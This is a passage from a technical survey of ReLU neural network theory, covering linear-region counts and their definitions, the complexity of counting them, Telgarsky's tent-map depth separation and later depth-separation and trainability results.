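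$$K\le 2(2d)^n\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{m}{k}\le 2(2d)^n\left(\frac{em}{n}\right)^n,$$

which is Warren's bound. For 100 lines, the factor $2(2d)^n$ is 8, although a line or a point has only one piece, and the second inequality replaces 5,051 with 18,473. Those two losses account for the whole factor of 29.

*Bounds on the realizations of zero-nonzero patterns and sign conditions of polynomials* (2024) still follows this plan. It adds a very large ball to make every set bounded, then deforms the polynomials into general position.

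The constant in the bound depends on whether zero counts as a separate sign. According to *Coin Flipping in Dynamic Programming is Almost Useless* (2020), Warren proved $(4emd/n)^n$ for points where no polynomial is zero, and later authors obtained $(8emd/n)^n$ for three signs by using two shifted copies of each polynomial. With three signs, 100 lines in general position have 20,001 sign vectors, because the crossing points and the segments between them have their own sign vectors too, and the bound is about 1.2 million. *Ordering Candidates via Vantage Points* (2023) extends Warren's theorem to sums of roots of polynomials and uses his result about connected parts unchanged.

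As the example of $x^2-1$ showed, a region can have several separate parts. When the parts matter, we need to bound their total number over all sign vectors, including those with zeros. *Refined bounds on the number of connected components of sign conditions* (2011) credits Pollack and Roy with such a bound, which grows with $m$, $d$ and $n$ much as Warren's does.

The count depends strongly on the number of variables, so tying weights together makes it smaller. In *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, Zhang (2026) studies ReLU networks in which a fixed affine map produces all $P$ weights from only $M$ adjustable parameters. The sign polynomials then have at most $M$ variables, however large $P$ is. By counting their sign vectors, Zhang proves that the worst-case error over a standard class of functions with $D$ inputs and smoothness $\alpha$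 cannot fall faster than $(P\min\{M,P\})^{-\alpha/D}$. A construction in the same paper reaches this rate.

### Cutting a line

On a line, a much simpler argument is enough. Suppose we divide the line into at most $t$ intervals in each of $k$ different ways. Each division has at most $t-1$ cuts, so the common refinement, which makes all the cuts at once, has at most $k(t-1)$ cuts and therefore at most $k(t-1)+1 \le kt$ intervals.

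Telgarsky moves the proof to an appendix because intervals can include or exclude their endpoints, which makes the bookkeeping awkward. Treating "just before 3" and "just after 3" as two different cuts removes this difficulty. Dividing the line into $x<3$ and $x\ge3$ cuts it just before 3, and dividing it into $x\le3$ and $x>3$ cuts it just after 3. Together, the two cuts make three intervals, one of which is the single point 3.

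By this lemma, the number of terms in a $(t,\alpha,\beta)$-semi-algebraic function on a line doesn't affect the bound on its number of pieces. Ten sign polynomials of degree 2 in one variable each change sign at most twice, so together they cut the line at most 20 times, into at most 21 intervals. A term can require each polynomial to be negative, require it to be at least zero, or ignore it, so there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible switches. Every switch turns on and off only at these cuts, so a formula with all 59,049 terms has at most 21 polynomial pieces.

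The refinement grows faster in more dimensions. Goujon and colleagues prove that ten divisions of the plane into three convex regions each can have a common refinement of up to 201 regions. This is far fewer than the 59,049 ways to choose one region from each division.

### Six meanings of "linear region"

The literature on ReLU networks usually counts linear regions, but researchers define them differently. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman found six definitions in common use. Activation regions and proper activation regions depend on the network's units, while the other four depend only on the function the network computes. The table applies all six to a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes $\max(-y,\min(0,-x))$.

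| Name | What counts as one region | Count in the example | Known algorithm for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 | yes, in polynomial memory |
| Proper activation region | the same, if it has full dimension | 5 | yes, in polynomial memory |
| Convex region | one polyhedron in the smallest division into polyhedra on which the function is affine | 4 | none known |
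| Open connected region | a largest open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 | yes, in exponential time |
| Closed connected region | a largest closed connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | 3 | yes, with no stated time limit |
| Affine region | all inputs with the same affine piece, connected or not | 3 | yes, in polynomial memory |

The function equals $-y$ on a wedge of 225 degrees. The wedge is not convex, so covering it takes two polyhedra, and the count rises from three affine pieces to four polyhedra. Unit boundaries inside the wedge create a fifth region, and two half-lines with their own activation patterns bring the total to seven. The network for $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ in the previous section likewise had five proper activation regions but three affine pieces.

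Each count in the table is at least as large as the one below it. An upper bound on activation regions therefore applies to all six counts, and so does a lower bound on affine regions. An upper bound on affine regions or a lower bound on activation regions may not apply to the other counts.

The number of connected regions can depend on whether regions are defined as open or closed. The function $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-y)-\max(0,x-y)$ is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. Those quadrants form two open connected regions but one closed connected region, so the function has six open regions and five closed ones. A closed region can also continue along a line inside another region, which some earlier authors overlooked. Stargalla and colleagues point out that an algorithm by Wang, published as a way to count closed connected regions, counts open ones after a small correction.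 The conference version of their paper contained an incorrect lemma about open regions, and ChatGPT found the error while they were using it to proofread the longer version.

### How hard it is to count them

Counting is hard under every definition, even for one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues start from a set of hyperplanes through the origin and pick a point that lies on none of them. They give each hyperplane one ReLU unit, oriented so that it is on at that point, and add up the outputs. Each cell between the hyperplanes then has a different affine function, so all six definitions give the number of cells. Counting those cells was already known to be #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The formula for general position doesn't help, because the hyperplanes in the hard cases are not in general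 position.

Deciding only whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is easy. For the four definitions that depend on the function, we group the units that share a boundary and check whether their kinks cancel. With two hidden layers this question becomes NP-complete for the same four definitions. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that computes

$$\max\bigl(0,\;T(x)+\varepsilon-U(x)\bigr).$$

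$U(x)$ adds up how far $x$ is from satisfying each clause of the formula. $T(x)$ is zero when every coordinate is 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else. For a suitable small $\varepsilon$, the output is positive only close to an assignment that satisfies the formula. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one region. A fast test for whether a network has more than one region would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

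With three or more hidden layers and $n$ inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than $2^n+1$ unless P = NP. All these results concern the worst case, so they are consistent with extraction programs having counted millions of regions exactly. But they rule out a general method that is always fast, even for networks with very few regions.

### The largest possible count

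Depth can produce a very large number of regions because one layer can send several separate parts of the input space to the same values. Each boundary in a later layer then appears once in every one of those parts. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives a lower bound, due to Pascanu and others, on the largest number of regions that a network with $n_0$ inputs and hidden layers of widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$ can have:

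$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1}{n_0}\right\rfloor\left\lfloor\frac{n_2}{n_0}\right\rfloor\cdots\left\lfloor\frac{n_{L-1}}{n_0}\right\rfloor\cdot\left[\binom{n_L}{0}+\binom{n_L}{1}+\dots+\binom{n_L}{n_0}\right].$$

A network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units can have at least $8^3\times137=70{,}144$ regions. It has 881 weights and constants. A network with one hidden layer and the same number of weights and constants has 220 units and at most 24,311 regions. With eight hidden layers of 16 units, a network can have at least 287 million regions, while a network with one hidden layer and as many weights and constants can have at most 121,279.

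Montúfar and others developed this line of work in 2014, and later papers, such as *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), credit them with showing that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *A General Computational Framework to Measure the Expressiveness of Complex Networks* (2020) traces how several groups tightened the upper bounds between 2014 and 2019. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, and *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) notes that some architectures cannot reach this bound with any choice of weights.

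By the refinement argument, a layer with $w$ ReLU units makes at most $w$ new cuts in each existing interval of a straight segment of inputs, so a network with hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$ has at most $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)\cdots(n_L+1)$ pieces along the segment. *Expressivity Saturation* proves this for all piecewise affine activation functions and derives a minimum network size from it. A function with 1,000 pieces along a segment needs at least 999 units in one hidden layer, or at least 27 units across three. Most functions with 1,000 pieces need many more units.

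### The counts that networks have in practice

These maximums come from carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found through theory and experiments that ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the exponential maximum, even after training. They also showed that in a randomly initialized network, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is roughly inversely proportional to the number of units.

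Goujon and colleagues extended the result on random networks to other piecewise affine activation functions. Under their assumptions, the expected number of regions per unit length along a path is at most proportional to depth times width times the number of pieces in the activation function. Adding a layer raises this bound about as much as adding the same number of units to existing layers.

Newer estimates of region counts are far below the theoretical upper bound. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimated the counts for networks of several sizes, averaging over five random seeds. At width 128, the averages for depths 2, 3 and 4 were 4,399, 6,136 and about 7,063. The upper bound rose from $6.61\times10^7$ to $4.36\times10^{15}$ over the same depths. The counts are estimates, so the true numbers may be higher.

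The exact counts reported earlier show the same pattern. In the network where Gaines and Bi found about 5 million regions, each of the four layers can split a region of the previous layer into at most 6,885 parts, so the upper bound is $6{,}885^4$, or about $2\times10^{15}$.

Training doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to its maximum number of regions. *Expressivity Saturation* reports exact region counts, within a bounded area, for small, fully connected ReLU networks trained on randomly labeled points. When the task was made harder by adding points to fit, networks of the same size ended up with markedly fewer regions. In the hardest cases, networks whose region counts dropped often also failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. The experiments cover only small networks with few inputs and random labels, so they don't establish that harder tasks have this effect in general.

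### Why a high count can mislead

A network can have many activation regions and still compute a simple function. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, a pair of units can add a boundary to the input space without adding a kink to the function. With 100 such pairs, one for each of 100 lines in general position, a network with two inputs has 5,051 proper activation regions and computes a single affine function. Counting distinct affine pieces avoids this problem, but it gives the same weight to a tiny piece whose slope barely differs from its neighbors' as to a large piece whose slope differs sharply.

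Even when the pieces are all different, we can't set them independently. Setting 70,144 affine pieces in the plane separately would take 210,432 coefficients. The network with four layers of 16 units has 881 parameters, so most of its pieces are determined by the others.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found that the density of regions rises steadily with model size, and concluded that density is a poor measure of a trained network's complexity. The paper favors a measure that also accounts for the size of each region and how much the affine pieces differ.

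*Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) found a strong correlation between region counts and accuracy across the architectures in a standard benchmark. The correlation was stronger for accuracy on the training data than on new data, so the count is a better guide to how well an architecture can fit examples than to how well it generalizes. Because the result compares different architectures, it doesn't imply that a given network improves as its region count rises.

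*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports experiments in which the number of regions dropped quite suddenly late in training, while the network became more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. In *Expressivity Saturation*, however, a drop in the number of regions often accompanied a failure to learn. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether a network has simplified a good solution or never found one.

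## Proving that a shallow network cannot match a deep one

We learn little about what one trained network has learned from its region count, but an upper limit on the count for every network of a given size can be used to prove that none of them can compute certain functions. If no such network can have more than a few thousand pieces along a line, none of them can follow a function that rises and falls a million times on that line. Telgarsky used this observation to prove that a deep, narrow ReLU network can compute functions that a network with far fewer layers cannot approximate unless it has exponentially many units.

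His theorem also covers units whose pieces are polynomials, so he counts how often the output crosses 1/2 instead of counting affine pieces. The crossing number of a function of one variable is the number of maximal intervals on which the function stays at least 1/2 or stays below 1/2. A constant has crossing number 1 and the ReLU has 2. For a network with several inputs, we first restrict the inputs to a line.

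Telgarsky calls a unit a gate if it is semi-algebraic, meaning that it computes a sum of polynomials, each included only where its sign conditions hold. Each of his layers is a group of gates, and the last layer is the single output gate. If that gate is a ReLU, his layers are the same as hidden layers.

### Few layers give few crossings

The first step follows one gate. Suppose a $(t,\alpha,\beta)$-semi-algebraic gate takes $r$ inputs, and each input is a function of our position on the line, with at most $N$ intervals and a polynomial of degree at most $\gamma$ on each. Then the gate's output has at most

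$$t\,r\,N\,(1+\alpha\gamma)$$

intervals, with a polynomial of degree at most $\beta\gamma$ on each.

To see why, we cut the line at the breakpoints of all $r$ inputs, which gives at most $rN$ intervals. On each interval every input is a single polynomial, so each of the gate's $t$ sign polynomials becomes a polynomial of degree at most $\alpha\gamma$ in the position. It has at most $\alpha\gamma$ roots, which divide the interval into at most $1+\alpha\gamma$ parts. One sign polynomial therefore gives at most $rN(1+\alpha\gamma)$ intervals in total, and combining the divisions from all $t$ gives at most $t$ times as many. On each final interval none of the signs change, so the output is one fixed polynomial of the inputs.

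For ReLU gates with affine pieces, the count is $2rN$. Each layer multiplies the number of intervals by at most twice the number of gates in the previous layer.

Starting from the line itself, which is one interval, and repeating the step layer by layer, Telgarsky finds that a network with $m$ gates in $l$ layers has crossing number at most

$$2\left(\frac{2tm\alpha}{l}\right)^{l}\beta^{\,l^2},$$

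provided $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at least 1. The fraction $m/l$ appears because the product of the layer sizes, for a given total, is largest when the layers are equal. The number of layers is in the exponent, while the number of gates is only in the base.

For 100 ReLU gates in two layers, the bound is $2\times100^2=20{,}000$, but a direct count gives a much smaller one. One gate is the output, so the first layer has 99, and these cut the line into at most 100 intervals. On each interval the last pre-activation is affine and crosses 1/2 at most once, so the crossing number is at most 101. Most of the gap between the two bounds arises because the formula allows for two layers of 50 gates, while the last layer here has only one.

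### The tent map

The second step builds a small network with a huge crossing number. Telgarsky uses the tent map

$$h(z)=\max\bigl(0,\;2\max(0,z)-4\max(0,z-\tfrac12)\bigr),$$

which takes three ReLU gates in two layers. It equals $2z$ from 0 to 1/2 and $2-2z$ from 1/2 to 1, and it is 0 everywhere else. Its graph is one peak of height 1.

Now feed the output into a second copy. As $z$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $h(z)$ goes all the way from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete peak in half the width. As $z$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $h(z)$ returns from 1 to 0 and the second copy produces another peak. Each further copy doubles the number again, so $K$ copies give $2^{K-1}$ peaks. Each peak passes 1/2 once on the way up and once on the way down, which makes the crossing number $2^K+1$. (Mukherjee and Talukdar give the number of peaks as $2^K$, which is twice too many, but their crossing number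 is right.)

Twenty tent maps take 40 layers and 60 gates, and their crossing number is 1,048,577.

### Wrong on half of the intervals

The third step compares a function $f$ that has many crossings with a function $g$ that has few. Label each point by whether the function is at least 1/2 there. $g$ has a single label on each of its intervals. The labels of $f$ alternate from one interval to the next, so if $n$ of its intervals fit inside one interval of $g$, then $g$ has the wrong label throughout at least $(n-1)/2$ of them.

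Some intervals of $f$ don't fit inside any single interval of $g$. Each of these contains a boundary between two intervals of $g$, and there are at most $\mathrm{Cr}(g)-1$ such boundaries, where $\mathrm{Cr}$ is the crossing number. Adding everything up, the share of $f$'s intervals on which $g$ is wrong from end to end is at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\mathrm{Cr}(g)}{\mathrm{Cr}(f)}.$$

If $f$ is twenty tent maps and $g$ is any network of 100 ReLU gates in two layers, this is $\tfrac12-20{,}000/1{,}048{,}577$, or just over 48%. With the direct count of 101, it is 49.99%. A constant function is also wrong on about half the intervals, so the 100 gates give almost no improvement over it.

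### The theorem and the area step

Telgarsky's main theorem holds for every $k\ge1$ and every number of inputs $d\ge1$. There is a function $f$ that a ReLU network computes with $2k^3+8$ layers, $3k^3+12$ gates and $d+4$ distinct parameters, such that

$$\int_{[0,1]^d}|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx\;\ge\;\frac1{64}$$

for every $g$ that a network of $(t,\alpha,\beta)$-semi-algebraic gates computes with at most $k$ layers and at most $2^k/(t\alpha\beta)$ gates. The integral, called the L1 distance, is the average gap between the two functions over the cube.

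The function $f$ applies $K=k^3+4$ tent maps to the first input and ignores the others. Its crossing number along that input is $2^{k^3+4}+1$. The bound on the crossing number of a shallow network $g$ simplifies to $4(tm\alpha\beta)^{k^2}$, which is at most $2^{k^3+2}$ for the allowed sizes. This is less than 1/4 of the crossing number of $f$, so $g$ has the wrong label throughout more than a quarter of $f$'s intervals.

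A wrong label alone doesn't imply a large gap, since both functions could stay close to 1/2. The tent maps prevent this. Where $g$ is on the wrong side of 1/2, the gap $|f-g|$ is at least $|f-\tfrac12|$. Over an interval in the interior, the graph of $|f-\tfrac12|$ is a triangle with height 1/2 and base $2^{-K}$, so its area is $2^{-K}/4$. The first and last intervals contain only half a triangle each, with area $2^{-K}/8$. Every interval therefore contributes at least

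$$\frac{1}{8\cdot2^{K}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{16\,\mathrm{Cr}(f)}$$

when $g$ is wrong on it. More than a quarter of the $\mathrm{Cr}(f)$ intervals contribute, and the total is at least $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac1{64}$.

The proof misprints the lower bound here as $\mathrm{Cr}(f)/16$, which is larger than the area of the square, and writes $k$ instead of $k^3+4$ in the exponents. The next line uses the correct value. Since $2^{-K}/8$ is also more than $1/(8\,\mathrm{Cr}(f))$, the same argument even gives 1/32.

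With several inputs, we fix all of them except the first, apply the argument along the resulting line, and average over the fixed values.

### What the theorem gives at k = 10

For $k=10$, the deep network has 2,008 layers and 3,012 gates. The theorem shows that no ReLU network with at most 10 layers and at most 1,024 gates can match it. This is unimpressive because those networks have fewer gates as well as fewer layers. The gate limit $2^k$ first exceeds the deep network's $3k^3+12$ gates at $k=13$.

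The theorem is this weak for ReLU networks because it also covers gates of very high degree. Its size limit allows $\beta$ up to $2^k$, and then the factor $\beta^{l^2}$ alone can reach $2^{k^3}$. ReLU gates have $\beta=1$, so counting their pieces directly gives a much stronger bound. The previous section showed that a network has at most $(n_1+1)\cdots(n_L+1)$ pieces along a segment. For the same function of 1,004 tent maps, this limit gives the following minimum sizes.

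| Hidden layers | ReLU gates needed to come within 1/64 |
|---|---|
| 10 | about $1.5\times10^{31}$ |
| 50 | about 54 million |
| 100 | about 104,000 |
| 200 | about 6,200 |

These figures are close to the best possible, at least for ten layers. On the interval from 0 to 1, a chain of $j$ tent maps has $2^j$ affine pieces, so one hidden layer with $2^j$ units can compute it. Dividing the 1,004 maps among ten such layers uses about $1.8\times10^{31}$ gates in total.

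The table also shows that the argument no longer rules out a network with 3,012 gates and more than about 280 hidden layers, a seventh of the original depth.

Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (2021) give a version for ReLU networks only, with $L^2$ in place of $k^3$. A network with $2L^2+4$ layers and $3L^2+6$ gates computes a function that no ReLU network with at most $L$ layers and $2^L$ gates can approximate to within 1/32. At $L=10$, the deep network has 204 layers and 306 gates, while the shallow one has up to 10 layers and 1,024 gates, so the shallow network now fails even with more than three times as many gates.

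*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method to separate networks with $n$ layers from networks with $\sqrt n$ layers. The task is to label a point by which of $2^n$ equal, alternating strips it falls in, and the shallow networks do barely better than always answering zero. For $n=400$, a network with 20 layers of 100 units improves on that answer by at most about $2^{-227}$.

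*A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also obtains larger gaps than Telgarsky's for ReLU networks and replaces his single hard function for each $k$ with larger families of hard functions. It acknowledges that his result covers many more kinds of gate.

### What the general gates add

The proof uses only $t$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it applies to any network whose gates can be described by polynomial pieces and sign conditions, including networks that mix different gates. One such gate is max-pooling, which returns the largest of several numbers. For four numbers, it needs six sign polynomials, all affine. Changing $t$ from 1 to 6 makes the number of gates excluded by the crossing bound six times smaller, which hardly matters because that number has 31 digits. The theorem therefore covers convolutional networks with ReLU and max-pooling layers.

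Gates that multiply their inputs are also included, since a product is a polynomial with no sign conditions. Networks of sums and products can compute polynomials of very high degree with few gates, which is why $\beta$ has the exponent $l^2$ in the bound.

Boosted decision trees do much worse than networks. A tree with $s$ nodes splits a line into at most $s$ intervals, and a weighted sum of trees has a crossing number of at most twice the total number of nodes. The interval counts add rather than multiply because no tree in the sum takes another's output as input. The theorem rules out every sum of trees with at most $2^{k^3}$ nodes in total, which is about $10^{301}$ at $k=10$.

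We could also use a polynomial gate to build the hard function. The map $4z(1-z)$ has one peak of height 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, and composing it $K$ times gives the same crossing number as the tent map, but the crossings are not evenly spaced. Most of the peaks are about as wide as the tent map's, while the few nearest the ends of the interval are far narrower. The area step uses the same minimum area for every interval, and the narrow peaks make that minimum tiny. Telgarsky writes in his lecture notes that the constant 1/32 in the proof there would then have to shrink as $L$ grows. In his original paper, he avoids this by using a weighted average of the gap, with weights chosen to suit the function.

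### The hard function is very steep

The function at $k=10$ has slope $\pm2^{1004}$ almost everywhere, and its intervals are about $6\times10^{-303}$ wide. A computer working in ordinary precision would not detect them. Standard random number generators return multiples of $2^{-53}$ between 0 and 1, and each tent map turns a multiple of $2^{-n}$ into a multiple of $2^{-(n-1)}$. After 53 maps the value is 0 or 1, and from the 54th map on it is 0, so a network that always outputs zero would match the function exactly on these inputs.

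A function of one variable can force a shallow network to be exponentially large only if the function is exponentially steep. If a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope at most $S$, then $32S$ straight pieces of equal width, joining points on its graph, stay within 1/64 of it everywhere. One hidden layer with $32S$ units can compute those pieces.

*A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) criticizes region-counting arguments mainly because they typically need the function's slope to grow exponentially with depth. Many people consider this pathological for a function we would want to learn.

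The exponential growth also depends on the weights. Suppose we lower the slope of the tent from 2 to $s$, so that the peak has height $s/2$. If $s$ is below 1, every copy after the first receives only numbers below 1/2 and multiplies them by $s$, so the result has a single peak however many copies we use. For $s$ between 1 and 2, the number of pieces still grows exponentially, but more slowly. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) studies the general question of which functions become hard to represent when composed with themselves, and uses the map $rz(1-z)$ to show how strongly the answer depends on the parameter $r$.

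### Separating neighboring depths

Telgarsky's theorem compares networks with $k$ layers to networks with about $k^3$ layers, or $k^2$ for ReLUs. No argument based on one variable can prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths. A network with $L$ hidden layers of $w$ units has at most $(w+1)^L$ pieces along a line, and a single hidden layer with about as many units as there are pieces can compute the same function of one variable. If $L$ is fixed, $(w+1)^L$ is a polynomial in $w$.

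Telgarsky guessed that with many inputs it should be possible to separate $k$ layers from $k+1$. Ten years later, Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved this for every fixed depth. In terms of hidden layers, for every $n\ge1$ there is a function of $d$ inputs that $n+1$ hidden layers compute with width of order $d^4$. A network with $n$ hidden layers of width at most

$$\frac{2^d}{2dn}$$

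has an average squared error of at least 1/24 on a suitable distribution of inputs, whatever its weights. With 20 inputs and two hidden layers, this excludes every width up to 13,107.

The proof makes many copies of a hard function instead of making it oscillate. The function is $\max(0,1-|x_1|)$ on a cube, and no affine function can approximate it there with an average squared error below 1/12. An extra hidden layer in front maps each of $2^d$ tiny cubes, placed near the corners of a larger cube, onto the original cube, so each tiny cube holds a full copy of the function. Safran shifts the corners slightly so that no hyperplane meets more than $d$ of the tiny cubes. Without the shift, a single hyperplane could cut half of them.

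A first hidden layer with $w$ units has $w$ boundaries, and these meet at most $wd$ of the $2^d$ cubes. On all the other cubes its activation pattern is fixed, so it computes an affine map there and we can merge it into the next layer. What remains is a network with one hidden layer fewer, which has to approximate the previous function. After $n$ rounds only an affine function is left, and the average squared error is at least

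$$\frac1{12}\left(1-\frac{wd}{2^d}\right)^{n},$$

which is at least 1/24 for the widths in the theorem.

This construction also involves exponentially large numbers. Its function has slope at most 1, but all the inputs lie at a distance of about $2^{d^3}$ or more from the origin. Rescaling the inputs to a reasonable size makes the function exponentially steep.

A threshold circuit is a network whose units output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Vardi and Shamir showed in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) that proving an exponential gap between two fixed depths, for well-behaved functions and inputs, would settle questions about threshold circuits that have been open for decades if the shallower network has at least three hidden layers. According to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), they also showed that constructions depending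 on essentially one variable can't give such a gap between two hidden layers and a larger fixed number.

A less steep function can separate deep networks from shallow ones if the networks must compute it exactly. In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran also constructs a function on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ with slope at most $2\sqrt d$ and values between 0 and 1. A network with three hidden layers can compute it exactly with widths polynomial in $d$, but one with two hidden layers needs at least $2^{d-1}/d$ units in its first hidden layer.

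The proof uses the function $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$, which no network with one hidden layer can reproduce on any neighborhood of the origin. Safran's function looks like this near $2^{d-1}$ points. If no first-layer boundary passed through one of these points, the first layer would be affine around it, and the one remaining hidden layer would have to reproduce $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ there, which it cannot do. So some boundary passes through each point, and no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of the points.

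This result concerns how large a network with two hidden layers must be, not whether one exists, and it gives no lower bound for approximation. Safran cites a proof by Rueß and others that, with no limit on width, two hidden layers can exactly compute every continuous piecewise linear function of up to nine inputs. When his paper appeared in August 2026, it was still unknown whether this holds for more than nine.

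Region counting doesn't help with the maximum of $d$ numbers, because along any line this function is convex and has at most $d$ affine pieces, and its crossing number is at most 3. But *A Depth Hierarchy* proves that computing it exactly takes a width of at least about $d^2/8$ with two hidden layers and $0.1\,d^{4/3}$ with three, for large enough $d$. The proof finds a group of inputs whose pairwise comparisons the first layer doesn't make, sets all the other inputs to very negative numbers, and again merges the first layer into the second. The gap is much smaller than an exponential one, but people use this function in practice, and its slope never exceeds 1.

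### Inputs that are zeros and ones

Telgarsky's argument doesn't apply when every input is 0 or 1, because there is no line on which a function could oscillate. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, count something other than oscillations. Their function is a product of $n$ factors. The $i$-th factor is 1 if $x_i=0$ and $\sqrt{p_i}$ if $x_i=1$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime. For $n=2$, the function's four values are $1$, $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt6$.

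A narrow deep network computes this product one factor at a time. If $a$ is the product so far and $M$ is a large constant, the next value is

$$\max(0,\;a-Mx_i)+\max(0,\;a\sqrt{p_i}-M(1-x_i)).$$

The first term is zero when $x_i=1$ and the second is zero when $x_i=0$, so two units per layer are enough and the network has $n+1$ layers.

For the lower bound, we write the output as a sum over all paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all the units on it are on and it starts from an input equal to 1 or from a constant. Otherwise it contributes nothing. So every output is a sum of some of the same fixed numbers, one for each path, and a network of depth $D$ and width $w\ge n$ has on the order of $w^D$ paths. But the $2^n$ values of the target are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients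 is zero unless all the coefficients are. Sums of $w^D$ fixed numbers can't include more than $w^D$ independent values, and therefore

$$w^D=\Omega(2^n),$$

which means that $w^D$ is at least a constant times $2^n$. With 100 inputs and width 100, the depth must be at least about 15, ignoring the constant. The bound places no limit on the weights. At depth $n$, only one layer less than the network above, it requires only a constant width, so it doesn't separate neighboring depths.

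The result depends on exact real outputs. Krishnan and Mossel note that threshold circuits of fixed depth and size polynomial in $n$ and $N$ can compute the first $N$ binary digits of the same product. They also explain why a version with yes-or-no outputs would be much harder to prove. For an integer $z$, the difference $\max(0,z+1)-\max(0,z)$ is 1 if $z\ge0$ and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs can replace one threshold unit, and ReLU networks can imitate threshold circuits with only about twice the depth. Proving that an explicit yes-or-no function is too hard for ReLU networks of every fixed depth and polynomial size, even with weights of limited precision, would therefore prove the same for such threshold circuits, which no one has done.

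### Whether training finds these functions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Telgarsky's result as a lower bound on approximation, not a theorem about optimization. Telgarsky writes in his lecture notes that gradient descent is unlikely to find networks like his, and he leaves open how to justify the depths people use in practice.

Malach and colleagues prove that gradient descent fails on a version of his function even when the network is deep enough to represent it. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how well the resulting change in the output agrees with the target, averaged over the inputs. At ordinary starting weights, the output changes slowly from one input to the next, while the target flips between $1$ and $-1$ on neighboring strips. The contributions of neighboring strips nearly cancel, so the gradient is exponentially small and the weights hardly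 move.

Their general theorem shows that if networks with two hidden layers can't do noticeably better than a trivial answer on a target, gradient descent won't learn it at any depth in a reasonable number of steps. The theorem assumes exact gradients over the whole distribution, a fixed number of inputs, and activation functions smoother than the ReLU, although they expect the result to extend to ReLUs. It doesn't cover the usual training, which estimates gradients from small batches of examples. An earlier paper, *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019), reached a similar conclusion for a family of fractal distributions.

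Depth can still help training. The theorem allows for targets that a shallow network approximates roughly and a deeper one precisely. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) give one such target, the function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. They prove that gradient descent efficiently learns it with two layers of sigmoid-like units, even when the first layer is held fixed. With a single layer of units and suitable data, no algorithm can efficiently reach an error below the order of $d^{-4}$, and standard gradient descent can't reduce the error below a constant.

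Shallow and deep networks can also differ in how much data they need. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) gives functions that networks with two hidden layers can learn from a number of examples polynomial in $d$, while networks with one hidden layer need exponentially many. These functions also oscillate faster as $d$ grows and, by the paper's own account, may not resemble the predictors people need in practice. The paper does not settle how the training process affects the gap.

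## Building a network from a piecewise description

Given the pieces and their regions, we want to find a network that computes the function exactly. ReLU networks compute only continuous piecewise linear functions, which are affine on each polyhedron of a finite division of space. They can compute every function of this kind, and a proof from October 2026 shows that two hidden layers are always enough.

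With one input, we can read the network off the graph. Suppose $f(0)=0$ and $f$ has slope 1 up to 0, slope $-1$ from 0 to 2, and slope 3 after that. Then

$$f(x)=x-2\max(0,x)+4\max(0,x-2).$$

The network uses one hidden unit for each breakpoint, weighted by the change in slope there, and builds the first piece using $x=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$. One hidden layer is enough for any number of breakpoints.

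With two inputs, one hidden layer is not always enough, as we saw with $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$. A first-layer unit bends the output along an entire line, while this function bends only along three half-lines that meet at the origin.

### Every such function is a signed sum of maxima

Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that we can build every continuous piecewise linear function $f$ of $n$ variables by adding and subtracting maxima of affine functions:

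$$f(x)=\sum_i\sigma_i\max\bigl(\ell_{i,0}(x),\dots,\ell_{i,n}(x)\bigr),\qquad \sigma_i=\pm1.$$

No maximum has more than $n+1$ entries, however many pieces $f$ has.

To see why, we start from the form that Preto and Finger use, a maximum of minimums of affine pieces. A minimum is minus a maximum, and the rule

$$\max(g_1-h_1,\;g_2-h_2)=\max(g_1+h_2,\;g_2+h_1)-h_1-h_2$$

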